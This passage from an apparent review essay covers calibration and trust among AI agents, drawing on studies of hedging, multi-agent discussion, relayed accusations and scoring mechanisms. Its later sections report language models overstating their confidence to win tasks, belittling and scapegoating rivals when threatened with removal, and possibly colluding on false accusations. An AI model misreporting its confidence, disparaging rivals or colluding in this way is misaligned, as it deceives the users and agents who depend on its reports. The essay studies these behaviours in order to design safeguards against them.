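The human persuaders used hedges about 40% more often than the models did. This didn't seem to make them less persuasive, because how much a persuader hedged didn't predict whether the quiz taker complied. Words for the top of a scale, such as "absolutely" and "completely", predicted compliance. Liu and colleagues estimate that Claude's heavier use of them accounts for about 1.5 points of its lead. This estimate rests on a correlation, and the words may accompany some other feature of Claude's style. DeepSeek used them even more than Claude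 but was less persuasive.

The word lists also omit "definitely", which Claude and DeepSeek use repeatedly in the published conversations. The list of milder boosters includes words such as "so", "right" and "well", which often express no confidence. The study therefore provides little evidence about the boosters that agents are most likely to use when they accuse each other.

People learned to discount a confident speaker that had misled them. After an exchange in which a quiz taker stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. For human persuaders it barely changed (60.0% and 59.1%), so the drop doesn't just reflect that people who know the answers comply less. The quiz takers could tell when Claude was wrong because they knew some of the answers. If agent B accuses agent C of altering a log that agent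 A has never seen, A has no similar chance to notice that B is wrong and trust it less.

### Acting on what the evidence shows

An agent that believes a claim to the right degree can still respond badly. A has to decide whether to rely on C, check C's work or do the job itself, and the best choice depends on how much effort each option takes and how much harm a mistake would do, as well as on how likely C is to succeed.

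Suppose A can accept C's test results or rerun the tests. Rerunning costs 2 units, and accepting results from an altered log costs 10. A can also pay to consult a monitor that raises an alert for 80% of altered logs and 20% of unaltered ones. Suppose B's message leads A to put the chance of alteration at 70%. Without an alert, that chance would fall only to 37%, and accepting the results would still cost 3.7 units on average, more than rerunning the tests. A should therefore rerun them whether or not the monitor raises an alert, and gains nothing by paying to consult it.

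If A had started at 30%, a silent monitor would lower the chance to about 10%, and A could accept the results. Consulting the monitor would then cut A's expected cost from 2 units to 1.36, so the check would be worth up to 0.64 units. B's choice between "probably" and "possibly" can therefore determine whether A should pay for a check, and in this example only the weaker accusation justifies one.

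Chu and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?*, built 324 scenarios in which they could calculate the best choice exactly. Each scenario states how reliable the partners are, what each action costs and what feedback it reveals. A model then makes three decisions in a row. Working backwards from the last one, the researchers found the lowest expected cost *V* for every possible history *h* of actions and feedback:

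*V*(*h*) = minₐ [ expected cost of *a* + Σₒ Pr(*o* | *h*, *a*) × *V*(*h*, *a*, *o*) ]

Here *a* is an action and *o* is the feedback that may follow it. A decision is optimal if it achieves this minimum. The formula includes both an action's immediate loss and what the agent learns from it, because better feedback reduces the loss from later decisions.

| Model | Decisions that were optimal | Scenarios with all three optimal | Paired histories with both optimal |
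|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.0% | 96.9% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93.2% | 81.5% | 97.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 90.1% | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 91.0% | 74.7% | 80.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 85.0% | 62.3% | 86.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9% | 58.3% | 83.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 81.0% | 56.5% | 80.6% |

The middle column looks much worse than the first mainly because errors accumulate. A model that chooses well 81% of the time would get three decisions in a row right only 53% of the time if its errors were independent. The counts also don't measure how bad each mistake is. Gemini chose optimally more often than DeepSeek, but its average loss, as a share of the gap between the best and worst available actions, was about three times as large.

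The last column separates reading the evidence from acting on it. It covers 36 pairs of partner histories, and the two histories in each pair differ only in the evidence or in the process that produced it. The best action changes between the two histories in 31 pairs and stays the same in five. Gemini, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek changed their action when they should have and kept it when they should have in all 36 pairs, but Sonnet chose the best action for both histories in only 31 of the 36.

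In one pair, for example, the cheapest choice was to keep the basic contract after a partner's success and switch to one that paid for performance after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet instead chose the performance contract after the success and a more expensive guaranteed contract after the failure. They adjusted in the right direction but bought too much protection both times.

Several models also paid for tests they didn't need. In 32 scenarios, a model could test one of its partners before part of the team was replaced, but no test was worth its price. Gemini bought one in 26 of these scenarios and Sonnet in 29. Of the 108 unnecessary tests that the seven models bought, 61 couldn't have lowered later costs, so they would have been no help even if they were free. Skipping a worthwhile test was less common, though Haiku skipped 8 of 42.

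Sonnet was much worse at learning from ordinary work. In one scenario, a model could follow one adviser's route or reserve the routes of two advisers. Reserving both was slightly cheaper at first, but a success would show only that at least one adviser was right. Following a single adviser showed whether that adviser could be trusted, which made later decisions cheaper. In 15 such scenarios, Sonnet took the more informative action once, Haiku never did, and GPT-5.6 Sol did every time. But when seven matched scenarios offered the same information as an explicit audit, Sonnet bought it every time. An agent like this might pay to investigate C after an accusation but overlook the option of giving C a small task that would reveal just as much.

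Better information about partners didn't reliably fix these errors. In 24 scenarios, the researchers gave the models the exact probabilities that followed from the evidence. GPT-6 Luna corrected four of its six mistakes but made three new ones, and Haiku corrected six of eight but made five new ones. The sample is small, but the results suggest that some agents would act badly even on perfectly calibrated reports.

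Unlike the quiz experiments, these scenarios concern other agents, but the models learned about their partners from stated rules and observed outcomes, not from a third agent saying that a partner was "probably" unreliable. An agent that hears such an accusation must interpret its wording as well as weigh the consequences, so it can go wrong in more ways than these scores measure.

### Confidence rises during discussion

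A might ask several agents about C and let them discuss the answer. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence in groups of three to seven agents working on medical, financial, ethical and other questions. The agents ran on off-the-shelf open models, from Llama 3.2 3B to GPT-OSS 120B, with no special training to use one another's confidence. In the first round, each agent answered alone and stated its confidence. In later rounds, it saw the others' answers, confidence and explanations and could revise its own.

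Average confidence rose by 10.49 points, to 89.3%, in discussions that ended with a wrong answer, and by 5.54 points, to 93.1%, in those that ended with a right one. That puts the starting averages at about 79% and 88%, so discussion narrowed the gap in confidence between wrong and right groups from almost nine points to less than four. This made confidence a poorer guide to which group to believe.

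Discussion seems to have moved agents about halfway to certainty, whether their group was right or wrong. Confidence rose by 50% of the remaining distance to 100% in wrong groups and by 45% in right ones. The wrong groups gained more points because they started lower and had further to rise, so their larger gain doesn't show that being wrong makes agents grow more confident. Agents that switched answers also became more confident, by 10.6 points in groups that ended up right and by 7.4 points in groups that ended up wrong.

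The discussions improved the answers overall. In 20.7% of them, the first-round majority was wrong but the final answer was right, while the reverse happened in 3.6%. But a lone agent with the right answer was often ignored. Groups overrode a correct minority and finished wrong more than twice as often (13.5%) as they finished with a correct minority's answer despite a wrong majority (5.8%). In groups of seven, the figures were 17.7% and 2.5%. If only one of seven agents has seen the evidence that clears C, adding more agents to the discussion may make it harder for that agent to be heard.

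Competition doesn't restrain confidence either. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 three-round debates on policy questions between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of its speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning. The average rose from 72.9% after the opening speeches to 83.3% after the closing ones.

Only one side can win, so the chances stated by calibrated debaters must average 50%. A model that gives itself an 83% chance gives its opponent 17%, so an average above 50% also means that the models underrate their opponents. Both sides put their chances at 75% or more in 61.7% of the debates. Each side stated its chances after writing its own speech but before reading the opponent's latest one. Two calibrated debaters with different information can occasionally both be very confident, so Prasad and Nguyen go too far in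 calling this mathematically impossible.

There is a limit to how often this can happen. When both sides claim at least 75%, one of them is wrong, and calibration allows at most a quarter of such claims to be wrong. If both sides are this confident in a share *e* of debates and exactly one side is in a share *f*, then

*e* ≤ 0.25 × (2*e* + *f*), and so *e* ≤ *f* / 2

Because *e* and *f* can't add up to more than 1, *e* can't exceed one third. The observed share was almost twice that.

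Three variations help explain the result. When each model debated a copy of itself and knew its opponent was equally capable, average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% lowered average opening confidence to 50.0%, but confidence still rose to 57.1% by the end. When each side could see its opponent's figures, confidence rose by a similar amount, from 63.5% to 74.2%, so the private figures were probably not a bluff. The models, which included o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are well behind current ones.

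Both studies measured how sure agents were of their own answers or arguments. Agents discussing C's conduct would presumably defend their own accusations in much the same way, but neither study tested this.

### What relaying can remove

A claim may also change as it passes between agents. Suppose agent B writes, "C probably altered the log; D told me." Agent E summarises this for A as "C altered the log," leaving out the hedge and the source.

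The experiment with model judges gives a rough idea of what removing hedges could do. GPT-4o accepted 19 percentage points more of the right answers when they had no hedge, and 6.5 points more of the wrong ones. The researchers had added hedges to right and wrong answers alike, and only for that reason does removing them look useful here. A speaker who hedges sensibly hedges weak claims more often, so a summary that removes the hedges also removes information about which claims are weak.

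In the earlier scoring example, the speaker who said "definitely" for likely claims and "possibly" for unlikely ones had an AUROC of 0.81. If E drops both words, A can't tell the likely claims from the unlikely ones, and the AUROC falls to 0.5.

Small losses also add up. If each agent in a chain kept a hedge 90% of the time, only 59% of hedges would survive five retellings. Unless some agents added hedges of their own, the claims would become more confident with each retelling, even though no agent had learned anything new about C.

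Some systems discard confidence by design. When the groups that Pitre and colleagues studied failed to agree, a moderator usually chose the final answer by looking at the agents' answers and explanations but not their confidence figures. That probably did little harm, because the figures barely distinguished right groups from wrong ones. Losing evidence is more serious, and in 300 of 3,211 failed discussions the agents ignored a relevant tool result or other evidence, left it out, or didn't share it with the agents that needed it.

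A retelling can also change who seems to have observed something, as when Claude Sonnet 4.5 credited the charity Heifer with a test that o3 had run. If agents leave out their sources, even with no intent to deceive, A can't tell whether three reports come from three observations or from one.

### Three reports and one source

Suppose A initially thinks there is a 20% chance that C altered the log, or odds of 1 to 4. Any agent that examines the evidence will accuse C 80% of the time if C is guilty and 20% of the time if C is innocent, so one accusation multiplies the odds by 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. B, D and E then all tell A that C altered the log.

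If B, D and E each examined separate evidence, their three accusations multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. The odds become 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If only D examined any evidence, and B and E are repeating what D told them, the odds rise only to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%. An agent that counts D's accusation three times in this second case will be 44 percentage points too confident.

A may not know whether the three accusations rest on separate evidence or a single source. Suppose it considers the two equally likely. Three accusations then have a probability of 0.5 × 0.8³ + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.656 if C is guilty and 0.5 × 0.2³ + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.104 if C is innocent. The ratio is about 6.3, so A should be only 61% sure. That is much closer to the 50% for a single source than to the 94% for separate evidence, because one mistake about an innocent agent, repeated twice, is much more likely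 than three separate mistakes. The fourteen agreeing replies in the Moltbook thread should be treated with the same caution, since they may also share a source.

Groups of models show the same problem when they talk before voting. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared the share of agents backing the most popular answer with how often that answer was right. The agents either answered alone or communicated in one of four arrangements, such as an open debate or a chain.

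The popular answer's vote share could understate or overstate its chance of being right. When agents solved school mathematics problems alone, the popular answer was right more often than its vote share implied. Agents that got a problem wrong tended to make different mistakes, so even a modest lead was good evidence that the answer was right. When agents passed answers along a chain on questions about common misconceptions, the vote share overstated the popular answer's accuracy, because some of the agreement came from earlier answers influencing later ones.

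A simple correction is to rescale each vote share to match how often answers with that share have been right before. This cut the average calibration error from 0.18 to 0.07, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.73. Rescaling gives every 80% vote the same confidence, whether the agents judged separately or most of them copied the first.

Huang and colleagues did better with a system that compares each discussion with a run in which the same agents answer separately. The system also accounts for who could influence whom and which agents tend to fail on the same questions. Its calibration error was 0.056 and its AUROC was 0.84. The separate run contributed less than the study's title suggests, since adding it raised the AUROC by less than 0.01. Most of the improvement came from the information about influence and shared errors. The system learned from questions with known answers, which a group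 arguing about C's conduct may not have.

Asking agents before they talk to each other would avoid some of the copying. In the discussions that Pitre and colleagues recorded, groups that agreed in the first round, before any agent had seen another's answer, were right 82% of the time, while groups that needed more rounds were right 46% of the time. Question difficulty explains part of that difference, since agents are more likely to disagree at first on harder questions. Agents that answer separately may also still rely on the same evidence. If B, D and E each read the same forged log, they can all accuse C without talking to each other, and A will still have only one source for the accusation.

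## Overstated confidence when confidence decides who is chosen

Even if agent A learns that only agent D examined any evidence about agent C, A may not know whether D stated its confidence honestly. D has a reason to overstate its confidence if A uses stated confidence to decide which agents to rely on. Some systems are designed to choose agents this way. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes task auctions in which each agent bids by scoring how well it expects to do the job. It warns that models overestimate their abilities and advises adding their past success rates to the bids. *Agora* (2026) adjusts agents' bids for overconfidence before it assigns a task.

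Both treat a high bid as a mistake, but an agent may also bid high because it wants the work.

### Poor estimates and distorted reports

Suppose agent A is choosing an agent for a task, and agent B says it has an 80% chance of completing it. B completes only half of the tasks for which it gives that figure. It may believe the 80% and be overconfident, or it may believe 50% and exaggerate to get the work. A sees the same record either way. If B is honest, A can learn to read its 80% as 50%, but if B is exaggerating, it can respond to that correction by saying 95%.

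In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) tried to separate bluffing from poor estimation by telling a language model its true chance of success. The model played the agent in a two-round game where a user either pays the agent to do a task or does it herself. The agent earns a fee whenever she hires it, even if it fails, but a failure can damage its reputation before the next round. The model reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail, and on 98% of those it would probably complete. Because the model had been told the odds, poor estimation can't explain the bluffs.

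If the two kinds of task were equally common, only 64% of this model's high reports would be for promising tasks. A user who knew how often its reports were overstated could trust them less accordingly, but she couldn't tell which ones were overstated. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could have gained from an honest agent. Even if she knew exactly how the model distorted its reports, 71% of that loss would remain.

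The model also overstated its confidence on real mathematics questions, where it had to estimate the odds itself. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 9.6 points outside the game and by 19.2 points in the game, so about half of the in-game gap came from the incentive. The difference in confidence between right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points outside the game to 13.9 in it, which made the reports less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones.

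Concern for its reputation doesn't make the agent honest. If the user believed every report was honest, she would blame a failure on bad luck, so a bluff wouldn't hurt the agent's reputation. Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is therefore not an equilibrium of their game, meaning an agent would do better by departing from it. The model bluffed less than the theory predicts, partly because it underestimated the user's trust. When she was certain to act on a high report, it estimated the chance at 68% on average. An agent that predicted the user's actions more accurately might bluff more.

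### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

The usual way to encourage honest reports is to pay agents with a proper scoring rule. Suppose A pays B a version of the Brier score in which higher is better, 1 − (*r* − *Y*)², where *r* is B's report and *Y* is 1 if B succeeds and 0 if it fails. If B believes its chance of success is *q*, it expects

*q* × [1 − (1 − *r*)²] + (1 − *q*) × [1 − *r*²] = 1 − *q*(1 − *q*) − (*r* − *q*)²

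B's report affects only the last term, which is zero when *r* = *q* and lowers the payment otherwise. B therefore earns the most on average only by reporting what it believes. If B believes 60%, it earns an average of 0.76 by reporting 60% and 0.75 by reporting 70%.

The penalty for overstating confidence by *d* is *d*², so small overstatements carry very little penalty. The penalty is 0.01 for overstating by 10 percentage points and 0.0001 for overstating by 1 point.

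A proper score rewards B for reporting what it believes, but it may not reward B enough for finding out more. Suppose B starts at 50% and could read a log that would move its belief to either 80% or 20%. Its expected score would rise from 0.75 to 0.84, so reading the log is worthwhile only if B counts the effort as a loss of less than 0.09. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) points out that all proper scoring rules reward honesty but differ in how much effort they encourage. An agent scored this way may therefore honestly report a poor estimate.

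### What changes when a place is at stake

Suppose A will hire either B or C, whichever reports the higher confidence. C reports 65%. B believes its own chance is 60%, and being hired is worth 0.2 to B on the same scale as the score. If B tells the truth, it scores 0.76 and C gets the job. If B says 70%, it scores 0.75 but gets the job, for a total of 0.95.

More generally, suppose that raising a report by *d* wins a place worth *b*, and that the score has weight *w*. The lie pays whenever

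*b* > *w* × *d*²

With *w* = 1 and *d* = 0.1, any benefit above 0.01 makes the lie worthwhile. A could increase the weight, but if a place is worth 0.2, the weight would have to exceed 20 to deter a 10-point lie and 2,000 to deter a 1-point lie. For any finite weight, an agent close enough to the cutoff would still benefit from lying.

A softer rule would spread the distortion more evenly. If B's chance of being hired equalled its report, B would choose *r* to maximise *br* − *w*(*r* − *q*)², which gives

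*r* = *q* + *b* / (2*w*)

With the same numbers, B would overstate by 10 points whatever it believed, up to the limit of 100%. A could subtract those 10 points if it knew what the place was worth to B. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives an overstatement of this form for agents that need approval to act on their own. It proves that honesty stays optimal only if approval doesn't depend on the report. It also proves that, under some further conditions, the best rule for the listener is a sharp cutoff, which gives agents just below it a reason to lie.

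Such lies are also hard to detect. The number of reports A needs to notice an overstatement grows with the inverse square of its size, so A needs about four times as many reports to notice an overstatement half as large.

### Agents competing for two places

*Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models respond to this incentive. Six agents searched for documents to answer each of 200 web queries, and the platform used the work of the two with the highest stated confidence. Two of the agents ran on Qwen3-8B, two on Qwen3-4B and two on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The researchers saved each agent's documents, evidence and initial confidence before asking the same model for a final confidence, so an agent could change only the confidence it reported.

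The researchers asked agents for their confidence under three conditions. The first was a neutral request to report it again, which shows how much the figures change when nothing is at stake. In the second, agents benefited from being selected. The third added what the researchers call a matched score, a Brier score on the same scale as the benefit.

When confidence decided who was chosen, agents stated confidence 0.218 (about 22 points) higher than under the neutral request. Of the agents that were initially below the cutoff for a place, 95.8% then reported confidence above it. The matched score reduced the rise to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed the cutoff. In all these reports, the agents were rating their own work.

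The matched score was too weak to make honesty the better choice. In the settings that Zhou and colleagues list, a place is worth 1 and the score has a weight of 1. Every overstatement that wins a place therefore increases the agent's payoff under the inequality above, because *d*² is always less than 1. The agents that stayed below the cutoff were more honest than their payoffs justified, perhaps because they gave the score too much weight or didn't do the calculation. The experiment doesn't show how agents would behave if the score had enough weight to deter most lies.

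Some of the movement was also noise. Under the neutral request, reports differed from the initial figures by 18.5 points on average, so the initial figure is an imperfect measure of what an agent believed. The 22-point rise is more reliable because it compares the same agents with and without the incentive.

Improving the agents' estimates didn't stop misreporting from changing who was chosen. Zhou and colleagues let the agents improve their beliefs together, which cut the average Brier loss (lower is better) from 0.414 to 0.198. They then had a program choose the most profitable report for each agent under the matched score. These reports led to the same selection as honest reports would have on only 2.5% of queries.

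In a similar simulation with the original beliefs, the DeepSeek agents had the most accurate initial confidence, yet their most profitable reports differed from it by 67 points on average, compared with about 20 points for the Qwen agents. This is probably because an agent whose honest confidence is low must exaggerate a lot to beat overconfident rivals.

### Removing the benefit of being chosen

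Compensated scoring removes the agent's stake in the decision. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) gives the example of a mayor who must decide whether to hold a ceremony in a park or a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so gains from a forecast of rain. The mayor works out what each decision is worth to the forecaster, pays a proper score for the forecast, and deducts the value of the decision made. The deduction cancels the forecaster's gain, leaving only the score to maximise. Boutilier proves that, when the mayor knows the forecaster's stake, every payment rule that makes honesty optimal has this form.

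In the hiring example, A would deduct 0.2 from B's payment if it hired B. B would then earn 0.75 by claiming 70%, compared with 0.76 by stating its true confidence.

The weak point is A's estimate of the benefit. Boutilier shows that if A knows every possible benefit to within δ, B can gain at most 2δ by lying. But B may need a large lie to make even a small profit. If A underestimates the value of a place by 0.01, B can profit from overstating its confidence by almost 10 points, because the score penalises a lie of that size by only 0.01.

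The audited pivot mechanism, which Zhou and colleagues propose, adds a charge for displacing other agents and copes with occasional checking. It works as follows:

1. Each agent reports its confidence, and the platform fills the places in the order of the reports.
2. The platform deducts the benefit of a place from each agent it selects.
3. It charges each selected agent for the value that the other agents lose because of it, judged by their own reports. With a single place worth 1 unit of output, this is the confidence of the best agent left out.
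4. It checks a random sample of outputs, including those of agents it didn't select. An agent in the sample receives a proper score, plus a credit if the platform selected it and its output was right.
5. It divides the payments from step 4 by the chance of being checked, so that the average payment is the same as if it had checked everything.

If B says 70% and is chosen instead of C, it is charged 0.65 and expects a credit of only 0.60. It therefore expects to lose 0.05 on the exchange and another 0.01 on its score.

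| Payment to B, which believes 60% | Expected total if B says 60% | Expected total if B says 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Score, and a place worth 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| Compensated score | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| Audited pivot | 0.76 | 0.70 |

Both mechanisms make honesty optimal, but under the audited pivot an agent loses more from a lie that changes the selection, which helps when agents calculate their payoffs imperfectly. When Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the calculated payoffs in a simulation, 18.6% of individual reports changed the selection under compensated scoring and 11.2% did under the audited pivot. With six agents reporting, the final selection matched the honest one 41.0% of the time under compensated scoring and 59.7% under the audited pivot.

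### Results with a payoff calculator

Zhou and colleagues also tested the mechanisms on the language models themselves, this time with a tool that listed the expected payoff of every permitted report. The tool didn't identify the best report, and the model chose which one to submit. The table compares these results with the earlier ones without the tool.

| Condition | Calculator | Average distance from initial confidence | Agents below the cutoff that reported above it | Same selection as honest reports |
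|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | No | 18.5 points | 0% | not reported |
| Benefit of selection | No | 38.7 points | 95.8% | not reported |
| Benefit and matched score | No | 22.5 points | 51.6% | not reported |
| Benefit and matched score | Yes | 32.5 points | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated score | Yes | 0.7 points | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot | Yes | 1.4 points | 0.8% | 85.5% |

The calculator seems to have made agents more honest when honesty was rewarded and less honest otherwise. Under the matched score, the share that crossed the cutoff was 75.3% with the calculator and 51.6% without it, though the prompts also differed. Developers should therefore fix the incentives before giving agents better planning tools.

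The good results for the two mechanisms show that models can pick the largest number from a table. Nobody has tested either mechanism on agents that have to work out for themselves that honesty is their best strategy. An agent that doesn't understand the rule about charges and audits might react only to competing for a place.

In the simulations, when the platform misjudged the value of a place by 5%, the share of selections that matched what honest reports would have produced fell from 100% to about 15% under compensated scoring and to 46.5% under the audited pivot. Such a small error matters because the penalty grows with the square of the lie. If a place is worth 1 and 0.05 of that is left uncompensated, a lie of up to 22 points is profitable under compensated scoring.

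Checking fewer outputs saves work but makes payments erratic. If the platform checks 10% of outputs, an expected score of 0.76 becomes an average payment of 7.6 one time in ten and nothing otherwise. In the simulations at that rate, the variance of payments was 15.4 times as high as under full checking for the web queries, and 30.1 times as high for a second task, diagnosing database faults. In more than half of the rounds, the platform checked none of the six agents. The proof that agents will report honestly assumes they care only about their average payment. An agent that dislikes risk, or learns mostly from its latest results, might respond differently.

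### Talking down a rival

The algebra also applies to claims about other agents. Boutilier's model covers any expert with a stake in a decision, and one of his examples is a hiring committee member who misstates the chance that a candidate will take another job. But the experiments by Zhou and colleagues and by Arghal and colleagues measured only agents' confidence in their own work.

Some evidence suggests that competition also changes what agents say about each other. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), four models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, debated in a group. In one version, the prompt said that only one could win and the platform would remove the losers. A judge model scored each message for exaggerated self-praise and aggressiveness, meaning language that belittles opponents instead of answering their arguments. When the task was to write a research proposal,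 the threat raised the average score for self-praise from 0.74 to 2.62 and for aggressiveness from 0.06 to 1.59. On questions with a definite answer, aggressiveness rose only from 0.08 to 0.31.

Agents also voted on whose proposal was worst. Over three rounds on the research task, the score for scapegoating (disparaging an opponent to protect oneself) rose from 0.04 to 0.48. The votes still broadly followed the models' public rankings, so agents weren't ignoring quality. The study measured tone, and didn't check whether the criticisms were true or how sure the agents claimed to be. The models are more than a year old. Still, the results suggest that agents under threat attack rivals as well as praise themselves, particularly when nobody can easily check the answer.

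An agent can lie with a smaller penalty if it both overstates itself and understates its rival. Suppose A asks B to rate itself and C, scores both ratings, and hires whichever agent is rated higher. If B believes that C is 10 points better, it must close that gap to get the job. Overstating itself by 10 points would add a penalty of *w* × 0.1² = 0.01*w*. Raising itself by 5 points and lowering C by 5 would add 2 × *w* × 0.05² = 0.005*w*, half as much, and each rating would look closer to calibrated. If A scores only B's rating of itself, B can close the whole gap by lowering C's rating, with no penalty.

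The audited pivot has a further problem with claims about rivals, because its proof requires that B can't influence the reports used to calculate B's charge. Suppose B persuades A to lower its estimate of C from 65% to 45%. B can now honestly report 60% for itself, win the place, and pay a charge of 0.45 for a credit that it expects to be worth 0.60. Even if A scores the claim about C with a weight of 1, the penalty for the 20-point lie is only 0.04, which leaves B 0.11 better off than if it had been honest. Under compensated scoring, B gains nothing from taking the place, so it would only lose the 0.04. This simpler mechanism therefore looks safer for claims about rivals, although nobody has tested either one on them.

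A false accusation is also less likely to be exposed than a false boast. If A believes B's boast, it may see B fail at the work, but if A believes B's accusation against C and rejects C, then C gets no chance to prove B wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) extends an earlier proof that, when the listener picks the option that looks best, no proper score can strictly reward accuracy about the options not taken. Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem by checking the outputs of agents that weren't selected, which they can do because those outputs already exist. A could similarly check whether C altered a log last week, if records survive, but it can't check how well C would have done a job it never got.

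Both mechanisms also assume that the platform controls everything an agent gains from its report. B may gain elsewhere, for example if C's damaged reputation brings B work from other clients, or if B's operator sells a product that competes with C's. A can't deduct a benefit it doesn't know about. Under compensated scoring, B would come out ahead by telling the 20-point lie about C if these outside gains exceeded 0.04. Zhou and colleagues exclude external benefits from their guarantee, but when reports affect reputations, those benefits may be most of what an agent stands to gain.

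They also exclude collusion. D might accuse C on B's behalf in return for praise in another project. D's score would drop a little, B would get the work, and A would have no reason to deduct anything from D, which didn't compete for the job. Boutilier advises decision-makers to prefer experts whose stake in the decision is small or aligned with their own. A can follow that advice by not asking B about C when both want the same work, but A would need to know about D's arrangement with B to see that D isn't neutral either.

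## Hedged accusations and false praise

Scoring rules and audits need a platform that can pay agents and check their work. When agents only exchange messages, the main penalty for a false accusation is that listeners trust the accuser less, and how much less may depend on the wording. If agent B tells agent A that agent C "definitely" altered the test log and C turns out to be innocent, A has good reason to trust B less. If B said only that C "might have" altered it, B can point out that it never claimed to be sure.

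### Why confidence persuades

According to the commitment account, people believe confident speakers because a confident speaker loses more if the claim proves false. Someone with poor evidence would often be wrong and suffer that loss, so listeners can treat confidence as a sign of good evidence. This works only if listeners punish confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, because otherwise anyone could sound certain without any added risk.

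*Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) tested the account on people in four experiments. In three of them, a confident sender and an unconfident one gave the same advice. Participants were more likely to follow the confident sender, but once they learned that the advice was bad, they trusted the unconfident one more. Two experiments also included pairs of senders who differed in competence. Participants followed the more competent sender, who then lost less trust over bad advice than the confident sender did. People therefore seem to punish misplaced confidence itself, not just bad advice.

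Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023), in *Speaker trustworthiness*, also examined the effect of the speaker's evidence. Their participants read statements from two witnesses to a car accident, who both identified the same man as a passenger, but only one was sure. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6, again after learning whether the identification was right, and a third time after learning how good the evidence had been. For 108 participants, the identification was wrong, but the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver. For another 109, it was right, but camera footage showed that neither witness could have seen the passenger's face.

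| What participants knew | Wrong, strong evidence: confident witness | Wrong, strong evidence: unconfident witness | Right, weak evidence: confident witness | Right, weak evidence: unconfident witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The statements only | 4.38 | 3.79 | 4.42 | 4.03 |
| Also whether the identification was right | 2.67 | 4.10 | 4.79 | 4.10 |
| Also how good the evidence was | 4.07 | 3.94 | 3.43 | 3.94 |

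The confident witness who was right by luck ended up less credible than the one who was wrong for a good reason. Pozzi and Mazzarella conclude that matching one's confidence to the evidence matters more for trust than being right. The design may exaggerate this effect, because participants always learned about the evidence last and may have given the most weight to what they learned last. The result is still useful here because the witnesses were making a claim about a third person, as B does when it accuses C.

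Participants rated the unconfident witness close to 4 whatever they learned. They did not mark him down for being too cautious when he was right or for having weak evidence, which is how an accuser who hedges on purpose would want to be treated.

Confident speakers can also escape punishment if nobody can say exactly what they were confident about. *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) reports five experiments in which people compared an overconfident collaborator or adviser with a cautious one. Confidence made a good first impression whether it was expressed in words or through nonverbal behaviour. Once participants learned how the person had performed, they rated verbally overconfident people below cautious ones, but still rated nonverbally overconfident people above cautious ones. Nonverbal confidence backfired only when it clearly referred to a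 claim that could prove false.

These people were expressing confidence in themselves, and agents that communicate in text have no posture or tone of voice. An authoritative style or a long technical explanation might have a similar effect, though this is conjecture. If C proves innocent, A can quote B's "definitely" back to B, but A would struggle to hold B accountable for sounding like an expert.

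The commitment account may also apply less well to AI agents than to people. It requires A to discover that the accusation was false, remember who made it, and recognise B the next time they meet, and it requires B to have something to lose. An operator who can restart B under a new name risks little by letting it say "definitely", and if a model uses the word out of habit, its choice of word doesn't depend on the risk.

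### What an interested speaker can credibly say

Confidence is most informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. In *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018), pairs of people with common interests conferred and then tried to identify a target that only one of them had strong information about. An experiment with faces supported the idea that knowing more makes people more confident and that their confidence persuades others. B and A share interests in this way only if B gains nothing from C's downfall.

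Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that cost nothing to send and that the listener can't verify. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much a listener can learn from such messages when the speaker's interests differ from its own. Let θ be the probability of C's guilt that B's evidence supports, and suppose that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A chooses a level of suspicion *y*, and B would like it to be higher than the evidence warrants by an amount *b*. Their losses are

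A's loss = (*y* − θ)²

B's loss = (*y* − θ − *b*)²

If *b* is 0.1, B would inflate any percentage that A believed and could cancel out any correction by inflating further, so no exact percentage can be credible.

B can still credibly use two words, "possibly" when θ is below 30% and "probably" when it is above. A knows this, so it reads each word as the middle of its range, 15% for "possibly" and 65% for "probably". When θ is exactly 30%, B wants A's suspicion to be 40%, which is 25 points from either reading, so B has no preference between the words. It prefers "possibly" when θ is lower and "probably" when θ is higher, so it has no reason to misuse either.

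In general, the largest number of distinct messages *N* that can be credible is the largest whole number for which

2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1

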